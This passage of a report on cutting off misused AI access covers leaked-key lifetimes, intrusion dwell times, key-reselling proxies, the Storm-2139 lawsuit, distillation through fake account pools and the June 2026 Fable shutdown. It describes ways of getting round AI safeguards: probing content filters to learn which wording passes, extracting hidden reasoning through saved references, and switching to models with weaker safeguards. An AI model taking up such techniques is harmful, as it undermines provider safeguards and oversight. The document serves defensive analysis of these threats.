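Withdrawing the software could not protect people who had already installed it. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. Each victim had to find and revoke their own credentials.

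A similar mistake led to a smaller incident at Chatwoot, which makes customer-support software. In May 2026 the company fixed a vulnerability in its blogging system without realizing that an attacker had already taken a key. Chatwoot's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the key belonged to an integration nobody had ever used. The attacker used it on and off for months to insert spam links. Unlike LiteLLM, Chatwoot didn't know about the exposed key, but as a precaution it could have replaced every key the vulnerability could have exposed.

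### How long leaked keys keep working

LiteLLM's omission is the normal outcome. GitGuardian, a French company that searches public code for leaked credentials, found about 28.6 million new ones in 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81% in a year. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) also gives the share of earlier finds that still worked:

| Year of the leak | Still valid |
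|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

These figures cover all kinds of credentials, but only those that GitGuardian could initially confirm as valid. The company sells tools for solving the problem, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its method is straightforward, since it only checks whether each key works.

The figures suggest that owners who don't revoke a key soon are unlikely to do so later. Only 23% of the credentials that leaked in 2025 had stopped working, compared with 36% of those from 2022, whose owners had had three more years to act. GitGuardian tested the 2022 group twice and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later. Owners had therefore revoked only about one in twelve of the working keys during the year. At that pace, half of the remaining keys would still work after another eight years.

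After the malicious LiteLLM release, an attacker moved faster, trying stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. That period includes the time it took a victim to install the software, so the gap between theft and first attempt was shorter. This is only one incident, and some leaked keys go unused for months, as LiteLLM's master key did for 136 days before its first known use. An owner can't know in advance how soon a leaked key will be used.

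### Automatic scanning and disabling

Software can automate most of this process. An AI provider gives its keys a distinctive format, usually with a fixed prefix, and tells GitHub what that format is. GitHub searches newly published code for it and sends any matching key, along with its location, to the provider's server, which checks whether the key is real and still active. The provider can then disable the key and email its owner. Anthropic takes part and disables the keys that GitHub reports.

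GitHub's push protection can also prevent leaks by checking code as a programmer uploads it and blocking the upload if it contains a recognizable key. According to GitGuardian, keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to go undetected.

Automatic disabling matters because warnings alone often don't get leaked keys disabled. GitGuardian sends programmers a free email alert when it finds their credentials in public code, and it sent 2.5 million of these in 2025. Yet 77% of the credentials it confirmed as leaked that year still worked when it tested them. GitGuardian can't disable another company's keys, so it relies on the recipient to act.

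However, scanning public code would have helped little in these four cases. METR's attacker got the key from a running agent, and Comet's attacker got 29 keys from a settings page. LiteLLM's master key appeared on GitHub, but LiteLLM had issued it for its own platform, so GitHub had no outside provider to notify, and LiteLLM already knew about the leak. More generally, GitGuardian finds that about 28% of incidents begin outside code repositories, in tools such as workplace chat.

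The Mexican company's key is the possible exception. Several Reddit users suggested that it had been public all along and became open to misuse only after a change at Google. Google had long treated some API keys, such as those for maps, as safe to publish on a web page. Once a developer turned on Gemini in the same project, an old public key could also call Gemini and run up charges. The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reported that Truffle Security, which makes scanning software, found 2,863 live Google keys exposed online. Nobody has shown that the stolen key was of this type. But Google has good reason to act on its own when keys gain access to Gemini without their owners' knowledge, because the owners have no reason to revoke them.

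### Why providers hesitate

A provider that disables a customer's key may interrupt the customer's business. The provider often can't tell whether the key is in an unused test script or runs a hospital's appointment system. Brinsa notes that a company may use the same key for its evaluation tool and its main product, so revoking it interrupts both. Customers fear outages too, and GitGuardian says this is why teams avoid replacing the old keys.

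Edge Impulse, which provides tools for building AI into small devices, discovered in January 2026 that public project pages might reveal customers' keys. It had no sign of abuse, but it repaired the pages the same day and began replacing the affected keys itself, according to its customer notice, *API Key revocation January 29, 2026* (2026). The risk was fairly small because the problem affected only development keys in public projects.

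AI Stats, which runs a gateway to AI models, replaced its internal credentials in April after a breach at its supplier Vercel. It left customers' keys in place but recommended that customers replace them, according to its *Security Notice* (2026). It had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

Leaving revocation to customers avoids unexpected outages, but it isn't complete until the last customer reads the message. OpenCode sent its warning quickly, the morning after the intruder reached its system, but a stolen key would still have worked if its owner was on vacation that week. OpenCode could not revoke the keys itself because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had issued them. It could have given those companies a list of the keys. It said it was working with all three, but not whether they disabled any keys.

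As a rough rule, if money is all that matters, the provider should suspend a key when the probability that a thief is using it, multiplied by the thief's hourly cost, is greater than the customer's hourly loss from an outage. If the thief costs $1,715 an hour and there is an even chance of theft, the provider should suspend the key of any customer who would lose less than about $857 an hour. The Mexican company, which normally used 25 cents' worth of Gemini an hour, would almost certainly lose less than that. A large online store might lose more, so the provider should telephone someone before suspending its key.

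Throttling is often better than either choice. The provider can limit a suspicious key to roughly its usual rate, which keeps most of the customer's service running while someone investigates. The thief and the customer then compete for the same allowance, so some legitimate requests will fail. Those failures can alert the customer, unless its staff have learned to ignore them, as METR's had.

When a key to a restricted model is stolen, most of the potential harm falls on outsiders, such as the people whose software an intruder attacks, rather than on the customer. Throttling the key still leaves the intruder with access. A provider that has good reason to think such a key is stolen should therefore disable it immediately, and apologize if it was wrong.

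## How long intruders go unnoticed, from breach investigations

METR's thief went unnoticed for three weeks and the Mythos group for about two. Neither delay would be unusual for an ordinary network break-in. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2025 were inside for a median of 14 days before the victim learned of them, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 416 days in 2011, the first year in the annual report's series.

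### Who notices, and how soon

Victims detected 52% of the intrusions themselves, compared with 43% the year before. The delay depended a good deal on who noticed:

| Who noticed | Share of all cases | Median dwell time, all cases | Median dwell time, ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 9 days | 12 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 26 days | 8 days |
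| The attacker, typically in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days | 5 days |
| Anyone | 100% | 14 days | 9 days |

Outside bodies such as the police report only the intruders that the victim's own staff have missed. If staff catch an intruder in the first week, the police can't report that intruder in the fourth. Later reports from outside bodies therefore don't show that those bodies are slow.

Some attackers announced themselves at a time they chose, which lowers the median time that intruders go unnoticed. Someone secretly using a restricted model has no ransom to collect and so no reason to reveal themselves, although one person did show Mythos to a reporter.

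Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post introducing Mandiant's full report, that the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defenses. The full report gives more weight to the mix of cases. Mandiant saw more espionage and more North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days.

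A change in the mix of attackers seems to explain the increase better than defenders getting slower. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant encountered. The median time unnoticed fell slightly, from 10 days to 9, for intrusions that victims found themselves. The increase came from intrusions that victims learned about from others, where the median rose from 11 days to 25.

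### How Mandiant's figure is made

Mandiant's sample includes only intrusions that somebody detected and that the victim hired Mandiant to investigate. It leaves out intruders whom nobody has found yet, some of whom may have been inside for years, and this makes the typical dwell time look too short. It also leaves out attacks that a company's software blocked within a minute or that its own staff cleaned up without help. Those omissions make the typical dwell time look too long, and nobody knows how far the opposing errors cancel out.

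The median also hides the slow cases. If every intrusion in the slower half had lasted ten times as long, the median would still be 14 days. Mandiant publishes the spread as well:

| Time before detection | Share of cases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A week or less | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% |
| 6 months to a year | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% |

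More than a third of the intruders went unnoticed for over a month. Mandiant doesn't report a mean, but using the midpoint of each duration band (and exactly five years for the last) gives about 115 days, eight times the median. This estimate is rough because the longer bands are so wide. The 6% of intrusions that went unnoticed for over a year account for more than half of the estimated mean.

Mandiant's measure ends at detection, even if the intruder stays for weeks afterward. One practical advantage is that detection can be dated to an alert, a phone call or a ransom note, whereas it is much harder to tell when an intruder has gone. Mandiant describes attackers who hid backdoors in the tools victims used to rebuild their networks, so the cleanup let the attackers back in. Such a victim might record a containment date and later have to withdraw it.

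### Why IBM's figure is 247 days

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), produced with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, measures the time taken to contain a breach as well as the time taken to identify it. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a news summary of the findings, gives averages of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 days in all. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the total was 2.5% longer than the year before, the first increase after five years of improvement.

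At the other extreme is Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), in which the security company reports a median dwell time of three days.

| | Sophos | Mandiant | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 3 days | 14 days | 183 days |
| Time to contain | Not included | Not included | 64 days |
| Type of average | Median | Median | Mean |
| Who is in the sample | 661 cases, 84% of them from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees | Targeted attacks on Mandiant's clients | 602 organizations that suffered a data breach |
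| How the dates were found | Sophos's own casework | Mandiant's own investigations | Interviews |

Part of the gap between these figures comes from what they measure. IBM's 247 days include 64 days of containment, and the remaining 183 should be compared with Mandiant's estimated mean of 115 days, not its median of 14. Much of the remaining difference could come from the samples. IBM studied data breaches, whereas Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its cases, so Mandiant's sample could include intruders who were caught before they took anything, whom IBM's would probably leave out. Interviews are also a less reliable way to date an intrusion than forensic work, although it isn't clear whether they make intrusions seem longer or shorter.

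Sophos's results depend strongly on which companies are in the sample. About 69% of its cases came from customers whose networks it already monitored, and intruders there went unnoticed for a median of two days. The median was five days for the other companies, which called Sophos in to respond to an incident. Constant monitoring plausibly saves a few days, though companies that pay for it may differ in other ways too.

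In IBM's figure, finding the breach took 74% of the time, so detection was the longer delay even among large, messy incidents, where containment can mean rebuilding much of a network. Shutting off one key should take an AI provider far less than the 64 days IBM gives for containment, which would make detection's share even larger.

IBM found that breaches lasting under 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, while longer ones cost $5.65 million. It doesn't follow that the difference is due "almost entirely" to speed, as SecureWorld claims. Breaches of data stored in several places took the longest, at 256 days, and having more to search and repair could well make them both slower and more expensive.

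Even a short dwell time may be too long. In the cases Sophos studied, thieves took data a little over three days after the attack began, and the attack was detected less than two hours later. Detecting the attacks a few hours sooner would have stopped many of these thefts, but victims who took two weeks to detect the attack, instead of four days, would have lost much the same files. Early harm like this makes an exposure window a poor measure of damage for a dangerous model.

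### When the intrusion outlasts the logs

After finding an intruder, victims need old logs to learn when and how the intruder got in. Mandiant investigated a series of intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a suspected Chinese espionage group installed on network equipment and servers that couldn't run ordinary security software. The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, much longer than the 90 days for which many organizations keep logs to save money.

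A victim that keeps 90 days of logs has no record of the first 303 days of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, or 77% of it. Some organizations keep logs for 360 days. They would lose only the first 33 days, but those logs would show how the intruder entered. The problem extends beyond this group. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so more than half of these cases outlast a 90-day log.

Many records disappear sooner. Mandiant notes that security software on computers often keeps alerts for 180 days or more but detailed activity records for only 7 to 30 days. Sophos found that cases with logs missing because they weren't kept long enough doubled in a year, largely due to firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours.

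Missing logs make revocation harder, because the victim can't tell which credential the intruder used first or which others they picked up later. The victim then has to either risk revoking too little or revoke everything. LiteLLM faced that choice in October, when it removed every member from its GitHub organization.

Missing logs probably also distort the dwell-time statistics. Investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving sign of it. Without logs, they have to rely on other traces, such as file dates, and Mandiant describes one group that falsified those dates and deleted login records. Some intrusions must therefore have started earlier than the statistics show. The error is likely to be largest for the longest intrusions, whose exact length already has little effect on a median.

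### What carries over to an AI provider

An AI provider has a large advantage over these victims. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied virtual machines and read the copies while they were switched off, so the security software on them never ran. Nobody can use a hosted model that way, because every answer begins with a request to a server that the provider or its cloud partner runs. That server can record the key, the time, the network address and the model. The main exception is a developer whose model runs on another company's platform, such as Amazon Bedrock.

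But the provider can't tell from a record of the request who sent it, because a request made with a stolen key looks like one from the key's owner. Network defenders face the same problem. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to weaknesses in identity, such as stolen or guessed passwords. In 42% of all cases, it could establish only that the attacker had working credentials, not how they got them.

A gateway makes an intruder harder to identify, as a shared network address did in one of Mandiant's investigations. All traffic to the cloud from a compromised part of the client's network appeared to come from a single address, so the investigators could not separate the intruder's machines from the rest.

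How long a stolen key keeps working should depend mostly on how the thief uses it. If the thief uses more than $1,000 of computing an hour, the owner will normally see the charges on a bill within a month, even if nobody is monitoring usage. METR's credits were free, so it couldn't rely on a bill to reveal misuse.

A quiet user of a restricted model is more like the North Korean IT workers than the typical hacker. Those workers use genuine accounts issued by their employers, and much of their activity is ordinary work. Several went undetected for more than a year. A contractor's employee who shares a login with friends is hard to spot for similar reasons, and so is an outsider who buys one. Mandiant also found criminals bribing contractors for their credentials. If a provider relied only on noticing odd behavior, four months would be a more realistic guess than two weeks for how long such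 a user might go undetected.

The provider of a restricted model can check each request against its allow-list, and only someone using someone else's authorized credential would get past that check. An employer has no list that would expose a fraudulent IT worker, because the worker is on the payroll.

Log retention matters more to a model provider than to most network owners because a request to a model may leave the provider only a request log and a billing record, while a break-in also leaves traces on the victim's machines. If the provider deletes the log after 30 days and discovers the misuse after 60, it may never learn what the intruder obtained or whom to warn.

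Keeping the full text of every conversation is expensive and intrusive, and some customers forbid it. A basic record of each request is much cheaper. A provider that handles a billion requests a day and stores 500 bytes about each one, enough for the key, time, address and model, would collect half a terabyte a day. Keeping these records for 400 days, longer than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, would take 200 terabytes and cost $4,000 a month, assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. The records would show when the misuse began and which other keys the same address had used, but not what the intruder asked.

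## Resold access and banned users who return

Disabling a key stops every request that uses it, but the person sending those requests may have other keys or may never have held one. Resellers handle much of the trade in stolen access. They collect many keys and forward each customer's request with one that still works. When the provider disables a key, the reseller switches to another, and the customer may not notice an interruption.

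### From a stolen key to a monthly subscription

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2026. One group gathered companies' AI keys from public GitHub code, as David (2026) recounts in *LLMjacking*, and tested each key by asking a model for a single token of output. The victims' security tools missed the tests, which isn't surprising, since one output token costs about an eightieth of a cent even at Mythos Preview's list price. Wiz describes thieves who use a script to check what a stolen credential can do without querying the model at all.

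Some thieves take over a developer's whole account. Unit 42, the threat research and incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned in August 2026 that these thieves can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts and logging. Revoking the key the victim knows about achieves little if the thief can make another. In several of Google's cases, the victim had never used an AI service, and the thieves used stolen cloud credentials to turn on Amazon Bedrock or the Gemini API. Such a victim is unlikely to be watching for AI charges.

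The keys then go into a pool behind a proxy, a server that passes requests along. Unit 42 calls the whole service a "transfer station", and Google calls it an "LLM Mixer". Many run on the same few open-source programs. A request takes roughly this path:

1. The customer buys credit, often anonymously, and sends a prompt to the station.
2. The station checks the customer's credit and picks a working key from its pool.
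3. It forwards the prompt to the AI provider under that key. The provider sees a valid key that belongs to a paying company, and answers.
4. The station returns the answer and deducts the credit, while the provider charges the key's owner.

A legitimate gateway works in much the same way, but its operator can give the provider an identifier for each user. A transfer station's operator has strong reasons not to. The provider sees the victim's account and the proxy's network address, so it cannot directly ban the customer.

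According to Unit 42, many customers are just developers who want cheap access. Subscribers to Jet Night, for example, pay about $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google thinks the service uses stolen keys to provide it. David reports that one criminal made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second.

Resale also explains how losses can exceed those of METR or the Mexican company. Google found charges of more than $100,000 in one day, or about $4,200 an hour, and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. Unit 42 investigated cases in which thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million before the theft was discovered and contained. Neither company says how long the charges took to build up, but at a steady $100,000 a day they would reach $1 million in ten days.

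Faster revocation shrinks a reseller's supply. The number of working keys in a pool settles at the number added each day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. If a reseller adds 20 keys a day and they last ten days on average, the pool holds 200. If providers and victims cut that average to one day, the pool shrinks to 20.

Customers notice only when the pool gets too small to serve them. If this reseller needs 50 keys to meet demand, cutting the average life of a key from ten days to three still leaves 60 in the pool, so service continues. The victims save a lot of money, but customers don't lose access until the average falls below two and a half days.

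### Storm-2139

Microsoft sued one such network, which it calls Storm-2139. It divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. Many of the users made sexual images of celebrities with the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two programs. De3u gave the user a simple form for requesting an image, and a reverse proxy relayed the request to Azure, where a stolen customer key authenticated it. De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewriting prompts and reported when the content filter had rejected a prompt, so users could learn which wording would get through.

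The key dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers that someone is using customers' keys to make prohibited images |
| Not published | Microsoft revokes the group's access |
| December 2024 | Microsoft sues ten unidentified people in Virginia |
| Between the filing and the unsealing | Microsoft seizes a website central to the operation, with a court order |
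| January 2025 | The court unseals the filings, and Microsoft announces the case on January 10 |
| February 27, 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam |

The security news site teiss reported the revocation but not its date, so the decision and propagation delays are unknown. The lawsuit came more than four months after discovery, which is far too slow for cutting off a key. But Microsoft wanted more than revocation because it alleged systematic theft from several customers, and a group that regularly steals keys can replace the ones it loses. Seizing the website disrupted the infrastructure that all the stolen keys depended on.

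Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the group reacted at once. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Some posted the personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online, while others emailed the lawyers to inform on their associates. One email, on January 11, accused a member of still using and selling Azure access. Another tip described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a different website that sold Azure keys.

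Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence that the action disrupted the network and deterred its members. The reaction shows that they were frightened, but Microsoft published no count of unauthorized requests before and after the seizure. The tips, if true, suggest that part of the trade continued, though the senders may have been rivals with a reason to exaggerate. The proxy software was also available from more than one code repository, so anyone with stolen keys could set up another copy.

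The suit was more clearly useful for identifying people. Within about two months, Microsoft had named four of the ten unknown defendants. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

### Mass collection of a model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies commonly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another developer does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers who want its answers generally go through proxy services, some of which also use stolen keys.

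In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three appear again in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, along with four others:

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
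| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts | Over 23 million in May to July; one proxy network had 5,380 accounts |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran its own proxy service through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million in May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days, through more than 1,500 accounts |
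| SenseTime | Not named | Bought transcripts from data vendors |

The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Only Anthropic has the full request logs. It should be able to count requests quite accurately, but outsiders can't easily check who was behind them.

Anthropic doesn't say how long any campaign ran before it noticed. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a letter that Anthropic sent to a US Senate committee on June 10. In it, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. If the campaign began on April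 22, Anthropic detected it within 49 days, but it could have begun earlier.

Those exchanges average only 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send, so a limit on each account's usage would have missed them. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts by comparing them with one another. The accounts shared payment methods, and their requests followed identical patterns with coordinated timing.

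Alibaba's campaign continued after the letter. If Anthropic counted the same way in June and September, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5. That is about 2.2 million a day for the next eight weeks, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled around the time Anthropic reported it, or Anthropic had at first found only part of the campaign. In both cases, cutting off a company with this many accounts took much longer than disabling a key.

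### Why bans did not last

Anthropic (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, disguised with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to a spare one. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly, but an operator with a spare pool only has to redirect its requests.

Proxy services work the same way on a larger scale. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, spread its traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

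Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the time a banned user needs to get back in, which fits this situation well. That time is close to zero when the provider bans one account in a large pool. If the provider bans the whole pool, it depends on how fast the operator can open accounts. Suppose an operator has two pools of 5,000 accounts and can open 100 accounts a day. The operator is back within minutes if the provider bans one pool, but needs 50 days to rebuild either pool if the provider bans both on the same day.

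This gives providers a reason to wait before banning accounts. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to a specific organization instead of banning them one by one. But the operator may keep collecting answers during the investigation. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an extra week would have yielded about 20 million more. The wait might be worthwhile for ordinary resale, but if the model is dangerous and restricted, a provider should ban each account as it finds it.

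### Answers already collected

A ban blocks future requests, but the provider has no technical means of deleting answers the user has already saved. The user can copy them, sell them or train a model on them, and deleting the files after training doesn't remove their influence from the model's weights. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, and banning every Alibaba account now would not change those models.

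Even a ban within a week could come too late to prevent much of the benefit of distillation. At Alibaba's peak rate, a developer could collect as many exchanges as MiniMax's February total in under five days. Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A long campaign does let a developer collect answers from each new model, though. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

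Some developers can get a model's outputs without an account. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic can ban the intermediaries, but the transcripts can still be sold.

A provider can instead make each answer less useful before it leaves the server. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, because the full reasoning is especially valuable for training. The API also returns a coded reference to the full version, which Claude can look up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that come before the reasoning, which is a common way to extract it. These measures protect answers even from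 accounts the provider hasn't detected, but only until someone finds another way around them.

### Slowing a return

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how long each remedy keeps people out, so the delays below are estimates based on how the remedies work and what happened in these cases.

| Remedy | Likely delay before a return | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Banning one account | Minutes, if a spare is ready | Its owner, who may be a victim of theft |
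| Identity check | Days or weeks to rebuild a large pool, less for one person with a borrowed identity | Honest users, especially those without suitable documents |
| Payment and device signals | Hours or days, until the operator changes cards and equipment | Honest users who share a card, computer or connection |
| Sharing indicators between providers | Hours or days, until the operator moves to new servers | Security staff, and bystanders who use the same addresses |
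| Court order | Possibly months for a seized service, longer for a person who faces arrest | The provider, which has to investigate and sue |

Identity checks raise the price of each new account. Suppose, using invented prices, that an anonymous account costs $2 to set up and one with a convincing identity costs $50. Replacing 5,000 accounts would then cost $250,000 instead of $10,000. That increase would ruin many small resellers, but a large AI company might still pay it, because $250,000 spread over 151 million exchanges is about a sixth of a cent per exchange.

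Anthropic can demand a check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers therefore don't have to go through one. Checks do little to stop the use of stolen keys, because the account behind a stolen key belongs to a real company that would pass.

Payment and device signals are better for finding related accounts than for keeping people out. A banned user can get around a block on one card number with a virtual card. Device signals, such as a browser's combination of settings, do little against a proxy because the provider sees the proxy operator's server, not the customer's computer.

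Sharing indicators stops an operator from taking the same equipment to another provider unnoticed. Unit 42 published 16 network addresses, two domains and a software label that it had linked to recent thefts, and shared its findings with other security companies through the Cyber Threat Alliance. Smith warns in *AI Token Jacking* that a match is a lead, not proof. Automatically blocking every match could cut off innocent customers, and operators can rent new addresses cheaply.

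Mistaken bans are already common in absolute terms. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, for violations of all kinds. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 230 a day. Those reversals were 0.4% of all bans and 10.6% of those that users appealed. The true error rate probably lies between these figures, since some honest users never appeal and the owners of fake accounts have little reason to.

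A successful block may also lead the user to switch to another model. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

The provider of a restricted model can check users much more strictly than one with millions of customers. Verifying every user at fifty organizations is a modest task, and a banned outsider can't regain access by opening a new account, because new accounts aren't entitled to the model. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. A banned outsider is more likely to return using another authorized person's credentials, so after a ban the provider should check who else at the same organization could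 have supplied them.

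## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The case involved no leak and no stolen weights or keys, so it shows how fast a provider can withdraw a widely used model when it doesn't have to find an intruder first.

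Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

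### How long the cut-off took

On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials to tell them its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source cited there, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, starting at 17:00 UTC (1 p.m. in Washington). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports the same deadline, also citing a source familiar with Anthropic. Both models were still running when the deadline passed, and the Commerce Department's written directive arrived at 21:21 UTC.

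Most of the later times come from services that copy companies' status pages. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves Amazon's. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) has the notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company with a gateway to AI models. The most precise times come from a customer, Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable about once a minute and recorded whether it got a reply.

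| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the directive | 0 |
| June 13, 00:50 | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 01:01 | Willison can still use Fable in Anthropic's chat and coding products | 3 h 40 min |
| 01:26 | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
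| 01:57:59 | Willison's script gets its last answer | 4 h 37 min |
| 01:59:00 | The script gets its first refusal | 4 h 38 min |
| 08:25 | Netlify posts that requests through its gateway are failing | 11 h 4 min |

The notices only approximate the moment of cut-off, since some came before it and others after. Anthropic announced the suspension 69 minutes before Willison lost access. Netlify's notice came more than six hours after he lost access, but it reported requests that were already failing, so the cut-off itself probably wasn't late. Netlify also marked the incident "resolved" on June 15, when Fable was still unavailable everywhere.

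Willison's figure of 4 hours and 38 minutes is therefore the best estimate for Anthropic's own API. It fits Axios's report that users had lost access by about 10 p.m. in Washington, or 02:00 UTC. But it covers only one account on one route, and Anthropic may have cut off other customers somewhat earlier or later. The script sent new, very short requests, so it doesn't show whether the servers let longer tasks already under way finish.

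Those hours include no detection delay, because the directive named the models. Anthropic had decided to shut them down by 00:50 at the latest, so the decision took at most 3 hours and 29 minutes, and propagation to Willison's account took at least 69 minutes. Some of the decision time may have gone into negotiation, since Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials were still arguing their case after learning that export rules were coming.

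If propagation needed 69 minutes, the government's original 90-minute deadline would have left Anthropic 21 minutes to decide. But the company may not have been working as fast as it could. It had only just received a legal order, and there was no sign of an attack in progress. The shutdown took almost nine hours from the 17:00 phone call in which Anthropic first heard the demand.

Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the model as a whole instead of revoking millions of individual permissions. Willison's script received error 404, "not found", with a message to use another model, Opus 4.8. A customer who lacks permission for a model normally gets a 403. Withdrawing the whole model is much simpler and doesn't depend on having a correct list of users.

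### Clouds and gateways

Anthropic had to ask AWS to turn off Fable on Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon's public notice came 36 minutes after Anthropic's. Nobody seems to have published a test like Willison's for Bedrock, so the time its last region stopped serving Fable is unknown.

Companies that passed requests on to Anthropic had less to do, since they could not keep Fable running over that connection once Anthropic refused the requests. GitHub (2026) had launched Fable in ten places, including its website, phone apps and several programming tools, and suspended it in all of them on June 12. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return.

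Revoking access is harder when a gateway has two suppliers. Suppose it normally sends requests to Anthropic and automatically falls back to Bedrock when Anthropic returns an error. If Anthropic cuts access at 02:00 and AWS at 03:00, the gateway's customers keep the model for another hour and may not notice the switch. An operator has to close every route, as LLM Gateway did when it suspended Fable on both its Anthropic and Bedrock connections. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributed that suspension to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, not to the export order.

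In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advises customers to check aliases (alternative names that point to a model), fallback rules, and whether any vendor could still route requests to a suspended model.

### Why Americans lost access too

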